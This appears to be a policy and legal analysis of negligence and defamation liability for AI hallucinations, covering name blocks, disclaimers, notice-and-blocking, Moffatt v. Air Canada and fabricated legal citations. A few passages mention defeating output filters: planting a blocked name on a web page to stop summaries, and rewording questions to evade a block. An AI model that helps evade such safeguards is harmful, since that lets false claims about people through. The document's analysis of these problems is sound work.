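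*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence that models can make this kind of comparison. The researchers gave five models five pairs of historical figures from the Mongol world, each pair sharing a written name. From the names alone, the models got all 25 decisions wrong. With descriptions from historical sources, they got 24 right and abstained once. The test is tiny, and the researchers had already matched each description to the right person, which a search engine will not do reliably. In another part of the study, Qwen3-8B correctly distinguished the people in ten pairs when it saw only the descriptions, but wrongly merged them once it also saw the names. It may therefore help to have the checker compare the other details first, with the names hidden.

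The same procedure works for organisations, and official records can make it easier because companies with nearly identical names may have different registration numbers or addresses. A system following these steps would have needed a court record or reliable report naming Wolf River before writing that a state attorney general was suing the company.

### Blocking a name outright

A cruder approach is to stop a product from writing a name at all. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days. Users found that it also stopped at several other names, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely accused both men of wrongdoing.

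A block of this kind affects everyone with the same name. One David Mayer, a theatre historian, had already faced years of trouble because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. The block also interferes with ordinary work, such as summarising a judgment that mentions the name or looking up a professor's publications. Someone could add a blocked name to a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising it.

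Even then, the accusation can get through if the model describes the person without naming them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* predicts that even a filter aimed at one specific falsehood would block some harmless mentions and miss some reworded versions of the falsehood. A name block is quick and cheap, so a company might reasonably use one for a few days after a serious complaint while it prepares a more precise fix. As a permanent safeguard, it does too much harm, including to the person it is meant to protect.

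### The accuracy principle in EU data protection law

In the European Union, people can also rely on data protection law, which lets them complain to a regulator without proving negligence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. It protects people but not companies, so it would not help a business like Wolf River.

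*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) argues that a fact a model has learned counts as personal data if it concerns an identifiable person and someone could retrieve it by reasonably likely means. This definition suits a memorised address better than an invented crime. A model may invent the crime anew for each answer, leaving no stored record to erase, so checking answers before users see them is a more practical way to keep them accurate.

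noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this point. The first, in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not stop the wrong date from appearing without also blocking other information about him. The second, in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed this with his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer produced the story after it gained web search, but argued that the false data might remain in the model.

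The Austrian regulator passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart in September 2024, and the case was still open there in March 2025. Both complaints are allegations, so neither establishes that OpenAI broke the law. However, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that telling users the output may be wrong is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in its favour, but a company cannot rely on European regulators to do the same.

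### Whether caution protects the powerful

The main objection to a rule against damaging claims is that it will mostly benefit people with something to hide. A corrupt minister or a polluting company would be glad to have chatbots avoid discussing their conduct. Outright name blocks deserve this criticism, since a person with expensive lawyers is more likely to obtain one than a shop assistant is.

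A rule that requires a source, by contrast, will usually let through true claims about ministers, because journalists and courts produce far more documents about them than about shop assistants. The rule also doesn't require the system to decide who is a public figure. A company shouldn't have to establish whether a published accusation is true, either. The Volokh Conspiracy would not require a company to investigate independently when its program accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject merely disputes it. The system can attribute the allegation and include the denial.

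The objection is stronger when there is only one source. A small local paper may be the first to expose a fraud, and a system that relies only on large outlets would suppress the story when it matters most. A wealthy subject may also persuade the paper to take the article down. Companies should therefore accept a single credible report if the answer names it, and shouldn't treat ordinary criticism of a politician's record as a damaging factual claim. A cautious legal department may still set the filter too broadly. Companies can find out only by testing it on true, well-documented accusations against powerful people and counting how many it withholds.

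### Mature or only prudent

Named-entity caution is prudent but not yet a mature technique. Its parts are available and affordable, a deployer can add the procedure to another company's model, and there is good evidence for retrieval and for checking a claim against a document. But nobody appears to have published a test of the complete procedure on accusations against living people, so it is not known how much it helps or how many true statements it withholds. A plaintiff would also struggle to show that it is industry custom. The best-documented special treatment of names is OpenAI's blocks, which are a poor example to follow.

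A court should therefore not find a company careless merely because it lacks these four steps. But the court could reasonably expect some safeguard against false accusations, because the danger has been public since 2023. The case against a company is strongest when its product already searches the web. If the product states that a named person committed a crime and none of the pages it retrieved supports this, the company had nearly everything it needed to catch the error. A chatbot without search cannot look for a source, so its developer has to choose between declining such questions and relying on the model's memory, and declining is clearly better when the question is about a private person.

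The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on its author's biography because he could recognise every mistake. AI graders identified known errors with an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of errors a grader finds with the share of its flags that are right. One person is far too small a sample, but a company could pay a few hundred volunteers from different countries, including some who share a name, to review what its product writes about them with the procedure on and off.

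## Warnings and correction after a complaint

Without changing the model, a company can also warn users that it makes mistakes or stop it from repeating a mistake that someone has reported. Warnings cost almost nothing, but the most common kind seems to have very little effect. Correcting a reported mistake has a much stronger claim to be part of reasonable care, because after a complaint the company knows which statement is false and whom it harms.

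### What warnings change

A *general disclaimer*, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is the same for every answer. A *notice at the moment of risk* appears only beside a dangerous answer, for example one about a drug dose. A model can also mark a detail, such as a date, as uncertain in the answer itself.

The best direct test of a general disclaimer found no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, each student saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. But the students were already sceptical, giving the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments,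 so the warning had little trust left to reduce. The sample was also small, so the experiment could have missed an effect that halved the odds of a student switching or more than doubled them.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. A bold disclaimer scored 3.40 on average, and text with no disclaimer scored 3.12, so people evidently can't report a warning's influence very accurately. One respondent trusted the AI system more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits.

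These two results fit the wider literature. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the experiments on how people respond to AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an older experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a disclaimer did slightly better. It helped people decide when to trust a model's advice on law school admission questions, though not on the study's other task. Most of the measures tested made people ignore good advice as well as bad, and this loss should count as part of the burden of a warning, just as over-abstention counts as part of the burden of a model.

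Users have reason to ignore a general disclaimer. If four answers in 100,000 contain a damaging falsehood, as in the earlier invented example, a user would read 25,000 answers on average before encountering one, and would see the same warning beside each answer.

More specific notices look more promising. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people who knew where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. However, none of the experiments compared risky subjects with safe ones, so it isn't clear how much a notice beside medical answers would achieve. The Hangzhou court requires such notices where important interests are at stake, but many companies have dropped their medical disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks removing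 these disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases use. A company that removed them for that reason would have trouble defending the decision, since they cost almost nothing to display.

Expressions of doubt affect what people believe. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which people had significantly less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 404 people, in which similar expressions of doubt made participants less likely to agree with a search engine's answers to medical questions.

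Having a model express doubt helps only if it does so about the answers that are likely to be wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking doubtful passages in an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked ones. The method is also weakest on confident hallucinations, so the most convincing errors are the most likely to go unmarked.

Links to sources may be more useful than any of these warnings, because they let users check the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional model. Adding links made people rely less on the model's wrong answers and more on its right ones, while adding explanations made them rely more on both.

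### Whether a warning can replace a safer design

The argument for fixing the design is that a company can do it once, while a warning leaves every user to guard against the fault every time. If a user takes two minutes to check an answer, the check costs 60 cents at the $18 an hour assumed earlier, 300 times as much as the 0.2-cent automatic check in the first worked example. Similarly, under the 1998 restatement of US product liability law, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so instead of issuing a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

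A company may reply that users who have seen the warning can protect themselves. They know what is at stake and can check the few answers that matter, while the company often can't tell which those are. This is a fair point about a lawyer with a case database or a programmer who is about to run the code. A warning that users heed also leaves less harm for a further safeguard to prevent.

The Hand formula shows how effective a warning would have to be before a check was no longer worth its cost. Suppose a product's falsehoods do 2 cents of harm per answer, and a 0.2-cent check catches a quarter of them. Without a warning, the check prevents 0.5 cents of harm. With one, the check is still worth its cost unless the warning alone prevents more than 60% of the harm. None of the experiments suggests that a general disclaimer prevents close to that much.

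The reply fails when the person harmed is not a user. According to the Australian university UTS (2026), the Munich case arose because Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. A disclaimer could protect the publishers only if readers acted on it, and readers often have no reason to. A landlord with ten applicants can turn down Anna Keller because of an unverified story about her dismissal, and he loses nothing if the story is false.

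Companies use disclaimers as a defence against people who never saw them. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to *Google* (2026), a Mealey's report. The Georgia judge in *Walters* gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight, but she had evidence of what the reader had seen. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware decision that let Robby Starbuck's claim proceed, Adams (2026) refused to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because she could not yet tell what they contained or who had seen them. Volokh argues that a company can be liable for libel even if it warns that its output may be wrong.

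The reply is also weak for users who have no practical way to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. A company therefore can't assume that a patient will notice a wrong answer. Even if the user could have checked, the company may still be responsible. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada liable although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

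### How notice-and-blocking works

Volokh proposed *notice-and-blocking* in 2023, loosely following the US copyright rules under which websites remove material after a complaint. In his example, ChatGPT had invented a federal prosecution and press quotations about a man he calls R.R. His proposal covers the first three steps below, and the last two make the block more reliable.

1. The person reports the false statement, preferably with the question that produced it and some evidence. R.R. could point out that the quotations don't appear in the publications that ChatGPT named.
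2. An employee looks for a source. For R.R., a web search and a search of a news database should be enough.
3. The company adds the claim to a table of statements that its product must not make. Software compares each draft answer with the table and removes any match before the user sees it. The company doesn't have to retrain the model, and after it has built the filter, each new complaint needs only a new entry.
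4. Staff test the block with many different questions about the person, including indirect ones. If 200 varied questions produce no repeat, they can be about 95% confident that the rate for such questions is below 1.5%. One or two attempts prove little, since ChatGPT did not repeat its accusation against Walters the next day.
5. The company applies the table to each new model and to its other products, and repeats the tests. Starbuck first complained about Bard, a chatbot that Google merged into Gemini in February 2024. Google argued that those complaints concerned a different product, but Adams would not disregard them.

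The Volokh Conspiracy accepts that reviewing complaints takes time and money, but does not treat this as an excuse for skipping the review. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 30 minutes on a simple complaint, the review costs $30. If each repeat of the error does $500 of harm, the review is worthwhile when it has more than a 6% chance of preventing a single repeat.

### What goes wrong with blocking

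The model may repeat the claim in different words. Starbuck's lawsuit lists 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between August and October 2025, and Google has not argued that any of them is true. Some are variations on one accusation. The products allegedly wrote that "multiple women" had accused him of sexual assault and, on the same day, that at least eight had. In September they allegedly described the accusers as women in the music industry. A filter that searched for the first sentence would have missed the others. By contrast, the claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears four times in almost the same form, and even a simple filter could probably have stopped the repeats.

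The software should therefore compare meanings instead of words. If variations keep appearing, the company can widen the block to cover every unsourced accusation of that kind about the person, which is still much narrower than blocking the name. Volokh is less worried about users who deliberately trick the filter, because he expects few people to bother and thinks those who do will probably know that the result is unreliable.

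Namesakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose John Marsh, a surgeon in Leeds, complains that a chatbot falsely stated he was convicted of fraud. Blocking every sentence that contains "Dr John Marsh" and "fraud" would also hide the real conviction of a Bristol dentist with the same name. The table should record the surgeon's profession and city so that the software blocks the claim only when it is about him.

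People will also report true statements as false. A minister on trial for bribery, for example, has a strong motive to do this. A company can't try the case itself, but it can check whether a reliable source makes the claim, as with any accusation against a named person, and block the claim only if none does.

Companies may still block too much, because leaving a disputed statement up may bring a lawsuit, while removing a true one rarely does. A sensible company would record the reason for each block and let other people challenge it. It should also review old blocks, since an accusation that had no basis in 2026 may be true by 2028 if a court has since convicted the person.

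### What people who complain receive now

Court cases are a biased sample of how large providers handle complaints, because someone who gets a prompt correction has little reason to sue. The cases that are filed give a poor impression. Starbuck alleges that he publicly alerted Google to Bard's false statements in December 2023, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit date from after the second letter.

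James Keene, an author and television producer, makes a similar complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. He alleges that false statements about him continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google they were wrong. In September a federal judge let part of his case proceed. Neither man has proved his allegations.

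Other providers have used blunter remedies. OpenAI blocked certain names, and Baidu apparently blocked answers about Li Xiaoliang, which stopped the false statements but also stopped the products from providing any other information about those people.

Public relations firms have begun to advise clients on the problem. Everything-PR News' *When an AI Tool Gets a Fact Wrong About a Client* (2026) covers getting the source corrected. This is sensible when a model has repeated an error from a web page, but it can't help someone like Keene if the cited page never contained the claim. A correction at one company also doesn't reach the others. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot also placed him at the Capitol riot.

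A useful reporting channel would be open to people without an account, since the victim may never have used the product. It would accept a copy of the answer from someone else, send the complaint to staff who can change the filter, and tell the person who complained what the staff did.

### Why knowledge changes the judgement

The first error can be excusable, because no company can foresee every falsehood. A complaint changes both sides of the Hand formula. Suppose 100 people a year ask about the complainant, the model repeats the accusation to 20 of them, and each repetition does $500 of harm. That is $10,000 of harm a year, and the company can prevent most of it with half an hour's work and one new entry in a table.

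Once a company knows about a falsehood, it can also face claims that require more than negligence. Volokh compares a company that has been warned to a reporter whose subject denies an accusation before publication. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper where nobody had listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. A bookshop can likewise be liable once it learns that a particular book is libellous. Volokh thinks that reasonable steps to block a reported falsehood should protect a company from liability for knowing defamation. Those steps would not excuse carelessness about the first error.

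In the Delaware case, Adams accepted that Starbuck's earlier complaints could support a finding of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice, and Adams left open whether telling the legal department is enough. Requiring proof about those people might tempt a company to keep complaints from its engineers. In a negligence case, doing so would count against the company, because a sensible company makes sure that a report reaches someone who can act on it.

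The same reasoning applies to dangerous advice, although the law is less settled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* describes a US case in which an appeals court rejected a negligence claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly contained errors about the deadliest species. Unlike that publisher, which could not change copies it had already sold, an AI company that learns its product is giving a wrong drug dose can stop it from repeating the error.

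Once a company receives a specific and credible report of a false claim, reasonable care requires it to look promptly for a source that supports the claim. If it finds none, it should block the claim, test the block with reworded questions and keep it in place when the model changes. If a precise block will take more than a few days, the product should decline questions on that subject in the meantime. The company doesn't have to guarantee that the falsehood will never return, but if the person reports it again, staff should find out why the block failed and fix it.

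## Setting the level of care for a particular product

A safeguard that is essential in one product can be a waste of money in another. An airline's chatbot needs access to the airline's refund policy but doesn't need a database of court decisions. Whether a company was careless therefore depends first on the product, the people who use it and what happens to them when it is wrong. It also depends on who else could have stopped the falsehood, since the developer, the deployer and a professional user may each have had a chance to stop it.

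### A procedure for one product

1. **List the foreseeable falsehoods.** Complaints, past conversations and lawsuits against competitors are better sources than guesswork. An airline should expect wrong answers about refunds, baggage fees and visas. It should also expect questions that have nothing to do with flying.

2. **Rate the harm.** The company should ask how bad each falsehood would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it would hurt a user or a stranger. An airline can still pay a refund that it wrongly refused, but it can't give back a holiday to someone who was turned away at the border.

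3. **Find out who can prevent it most cheaply.** The airline can look up its own refund rule in an instant. The model's developer may never have seen the rule, and the passenger has no reason to doubt the answer. If several parties could each prevent a serious falsehood cheaply, it is reasonable to expect all of them to try.

4. **Choose the mitigations, counting only the harm that is left.** Suppose a product's errors do 5 cents of harm per answer, and retrieval grounding prevents 80% of it. A second check that catches half of the remaining errors is then worth 0.5 cents per answer, not 2.5 cents.

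5. **Test the finished product on its own questions.** If 300 varied answers contain no serious error, the rate for such questions is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for baggage fees, but it is far too loose for drug doses.

6. **Keep records.** These should include the test results and the safeguards the company rejected, with its reasons. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a proposal about AI systems that carry out tasks, would have whoever controls the logging keep tamper-evident records. If the logs were missing, a court could draw conclusions against that company.

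### Four products

The following costs use the invented prices from earlier: $1 per million tokens of text read, $5 per thousand web searches and 1 cent per legal citation looked up. They leave out licences, testing and users' waiting time. All four products also need a way for people to report false statements.

A **general chatbot** answers questions on every subject, so its maker can't prepare for each one. If 30% of answers need a web search at 1.1 cents, searching adds an average of about 0.3 cents per answer. Checking links and quotations adds very little. The maker can save more expensive checks for accusations and for medical, legal or financial claims. If 5% of answers contain three such claims each, checking them adds another 0.2 cents to the average. Verifying all 20 claims in a long answer would cost 22 cents, which is hard to justify for a question about film directors.

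An **airline's customer-service bot** has a much narrower job. Retrieving and reading 3,000 tokens of the airline's policies costs 0.3 cents per answer. If one answer in 10,000 misstates a rule and costs a customer $500, errors cost customers an average of 5 cents per answer, so retrieval pays for itself if it prevents 6% of them. A second model can then check answers about fares, refunds and deadlines against the policy. If a third of all answers need this check, it adds an average of 0.1 cents per answer. The airline can also have the bot decline unrelated questions or pass them to staff, so the bot doesn't need an elaborate procedure for handling accusations against strangers.

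A **legal research tool** might cite five cases in an answer. Retrieval costs 0.6 cents and looking up the five citations costs 5 cents, though a publisher with its own database would pay less. Having a model read 6,000 tokens of each case to check whether it supports the point adds 3 cents. The total is 8.6 cents, about what a lawyer who charges $300 an hour bills for one second. A second opinion on whether the answer omits the right authority costs even less, since the models Demir tested cost between 0.001 and 0.07 cents per question.

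The lookup depends on an accurate database. The judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his 2023 sanctions order. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the decision's full text, with linked citations, and removed it within days. A legal publisher should therefore keep fabricated cases that courts discuss separate from real ones.

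A **health information service** has the most to lose from a single error. Retrieval from selected medical sources costs 0.6 cents per answer. If an answer makes three claims about doses, drug interactions or diagnoses, checking them against those sources adds 1.8 cents. The service could also withhold any claim that fails the check until a pharmacist has reviewed it. If 1% of answers need a two-minute review by a pharmacist at $60 an hour, this adds 2 cents per answer. Together these measures cost 4.4 cents. If one answer in 100,000 would otherwise cause a $50,000 injury, the measures are worthwhile if they prevent more than about 9% of those injuries.

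Reasonable care requires the measures in the first two columns of the table. Those in the first column are cheap or basic to what the product does, and those in the second are justified by how much harm an error could do.

| Product | Minimum | Expected because of the stakes | Optional | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Search for recent events, or admit ignorance; check links and quotations | Require a source for accusations and high-risk advice; show notices beside such advice | Verify every claim; use probes | 0.3 cents, plus 0.2 for the stakes |
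| Airline bot | Answer from current policies; pass other questions to staff | Recheck answers about fares, refunds and deadlines | Search the web; verify general travel tips | 0.3 cents, plus 0.1 for the stakes |
| Legal research tool | Search a maintained database; look up every citation and quotation; report when no authority is found | Check that each case supports the point and is still good law | Verify background statements that cite nothing | 5.6 cents, plus 3 for the stakes |
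| Health information service | Use selected, dated sources; decline if they have no answer; direct emergencies to urgent help | Check doses, interactions and diagnoses; have a person review doubtful ones | Verify general wellness tips | 0.6 cents, plus 3.8 for the stakes |

A real company should replace these figures with its own. The legal tool's minimum costs the most here only because of the price assumed for lookups.

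### What the deployer owes

Each party's duty depends mostly on what it controls. The developer should tell deployers how often its model guesses and on what kinds of question, and the deployer is responsible for the documents and checks it chooses. A professional user has the last chance to catch an error before it reaches a court or a patient. According to Yao, California's AB 316 stops a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence.

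The clearest ruling on a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied for a refund within a week, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

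The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, whether they came from an ordinary web page or a chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

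Links usually help people check an answer, but here the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. A deployer that contradicts its own policy therefore can't rely on a link to correct the error.

The ruling is much less helpful on how much care is enough. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot probably wasn't built on a modern language model, since the conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal inferred carelessness from the contradiction without considering what the airline could have installed or what it would have cost. An airline with good retrieval and a thorough test file might have had a stronger defense. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on or any evidence of the correct fare, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

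Lawyers disagree somewhat about the ruling's importance. Sookman (2024) calls it a milestone, but also an incremental extension of earlier law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Other courts need not follow this small-claims ruling, but it is hard to dispute its central point that the answers a company gives customers through a machine are still the company's answers.

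### Lawyers who did not check

Rules for individual professionals are less developed than those for companies. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that the EU's AI Act concentrates on institutions that deploy AI and generally overlooks professionals who use consumer chatbots. For lawyers, courts have filled the gap by applying a duty that long predates AI.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court rejected a lawyer's excuse that he had not known AI could fabricate authorities. The court held that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read what they cite, according to TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. If he had read the authorities, he would have discovered the problem even without knowing anything about AI. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had not verified an AI-drafted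 brief and had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it. The European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of errors, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026).

Some courts are turning the duty into a formal rule. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Demir describes a similar proposal in Texas, which would also cover quotations and holdings.

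The researcher Damien Charlotin's public tracker of such cases, started in April 2025, had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, up from 2,203 five weeks earlier. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is very large. That is plausible, but the tracker can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

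Not every entry involves a lawyer or a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where there was a sum of money, the median was $3,000. Most entries don't identify the AI tool, but of the 117 lawyers' entries that do, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

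### Whether the lawyer's failure excuses the toolmaker

One of those products, Westlaw's CoCounsel, featured in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* explains that a lawyer appointed to a criminal appeal had only recently adopted CoCounsel when he had a staff member draft the briefs with it. He didn't check the result properly, and his main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misdescribed rulings. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

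Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, object that the lawyer lost his fee and the defendant lost his lawyer, while Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel and had promoted its reliability, was not named in any proceeding. They want product liability law to apply to the toolmaker. The court was disciplining a lawyer who had appeared before it. It had no claim against Thomson Reuters to decide, so the outcome doesn't show that it cleared the company.

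In a negligence case, the toolmaker would probably argue that the real cause of the harm was the lawyer's failure to check. Every case in the tracker has weakened that argument, because a company selling to lawyers must now expect some of them not to check. The company can also prevent many errors more cheaply than lawyers can. Suppose a tool invents 6.57% of its citations, the rate measured for GPT-5.1, and lawyers catch 90% of the invented ones. A lookup that costs 1 cent per citation and stops 80% of the invented ones is still worthwhile if each one that lawyers miss does at least $1.90 of harm. Without the lawyers' checks, that threshold would be 19 cents, so their checks make the lookup less valuable but far from unnecessary.

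Yao would divide the blame according to what the tool showed the lawyer. If it presented invented cases as retrieved authority, with no sources or sign of doubt, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and displayed an instruction to check a legal database, the lawyer would bear most of the fault. Yao compares this with prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient.

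This is a sensible division as long as the label is specific. A tool that marks three cases as found and one as not found shows the lawyer which citation to check. A general reminder on every page to check their work adds nothing to the duty lawyers already have, and it shouldn't excuse a toolmaker that left out an inexpensive lookup.

A lawyer's failure to read the cases will usually reduce the toolmaker's share of the blame, and only sometimes remove it. The injured person still has to prove the claim, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. A claim for negligent misrepresentation can avoid that obstacle, because it covers false information that a business carelessly supplies for others' guidance. But the person suing must have reasonably relied on the information, and a lawyer who ignored a professional duty to read the cases would struggle to prove that.

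The people harmed by such filings are often on the other side of the lawsuit. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, after defending itself against two frivolous lawsuits by a person who had used ChatGPT for advice and documents (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, 2026). OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the claim, and Jetstream Security, a software company following the case, described that request as undecided. Because this case has no professional to take the blame, it may reveal more than *Farris* about what a developer owes.

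### What economic models predict

Economists instead approach the division by asking which rule would lead each party to take the right amount of care. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) considers an expert, such as a doctor, who uses AI to decide whether to take a risky step. The step benefits the expert, but in bad circumstances it does greater harm to somebody else. The AI's advice is reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise it is a hallucination, which is right half the time by chance. The expert can pay to check the advice, and the developer can pay to raise ρ, but customers can't see how much the developer has spent.

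An expert who has to pay for any harm makes the best choice for everyone. In one of the economists' examples, the gain is 4, the harm is 20, the expert's reputation suffers a loss of 4 if things go wrong, the chance of bad circumstances is 30%, and a check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. With these values, their formulas imply that the expert should check favourable advice when ρ is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range the advice is too poor to justify the risk, and above it hallucinations are too rare to be worth looking for. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, since it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

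If the developer has to pay instead, it has a reason to invest. Harm occurs when the circumstances are bad, the advice is a hallucination and luck makes it favourable. With the probability of bad circumstances written as q and the harm as H, the expected harm is:

q × (1 − ρ)/2 × H

In the example this equals 3 × (1 − ρ), so raising ρ by 10 percentage points saves the developer 0.3. But an expert who no longer pays for the harm has less reason to check, and in this example never checks.

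Experts' skill at checking can also make a developer less careful. If experts did check and caught 80% of hallucinations, the same improvement in accuracy would save the developer only 0.06. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can therefore lead to a product that is less accurate than is efficient.

They conclude that making the expert pay can be better only where checking is worthwhile. Once the technology is accurate enough, making the developer pay is always better, because checking adds little and only the developer can improve accuracy further. If they are right, the fall in the tracker's numbers is a reason to expect more from toolmakers over time, even while courts continue to punish lawyers.

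Under one intermediate rule, the developer would pay only if the expert had checked. Experts would then check too often, sometimes just to shift the blame, and would need to prove that they had checked. Another rule would split the loss between the two. Raising the expert's share leads to better checking but less accurate products, because the developer then pays less.

In the model, making the expert pay would give both parties the right incentives if customers could see how accurate a product was, because the developer could charge more for better accuracy. Publishing error rates would therefore give developers some of the same incentive to improve accuracy as lawsuits do, without changing who pays. General rankings of AI models already help a little, but a law firm needs error rates for the finished tool on legal questions.

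De Chiara and colleagues discuss an older model of ordinary products, by Hay and Spier, in which holding users responsible works well if they can pay for all the harm and can see how safe the product is. If they can't pay in full, it may be better for the manufacturer to cover the shortfall. This matters in cases like Nippon's, because someone without a lawyer may be unable to pay an opponent's costs.

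These models are a limited guide to negligence because they mostly assume that whoever is liable pays for every harm, however careful they were. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. The models also assume that people calculate well, which is hard to reconcile with lawyers risking their careers to save an hour of reading. They support dividing responsibility between toolmakers and professionals, but can't determine each side's share.

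### Accuracy claims in marketing

Advertising can raise the level of care that people may fairly expect. A customer who reads that a product almost never hallucinates has less reason to check its answers, which gives a company that knows this more reason to make sure the claim is true.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's investigators concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that when it advertised such figures it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor.

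To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a company would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At one minute each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours. A company that hasn't done a review on this scale shouldn't advertise the rate.

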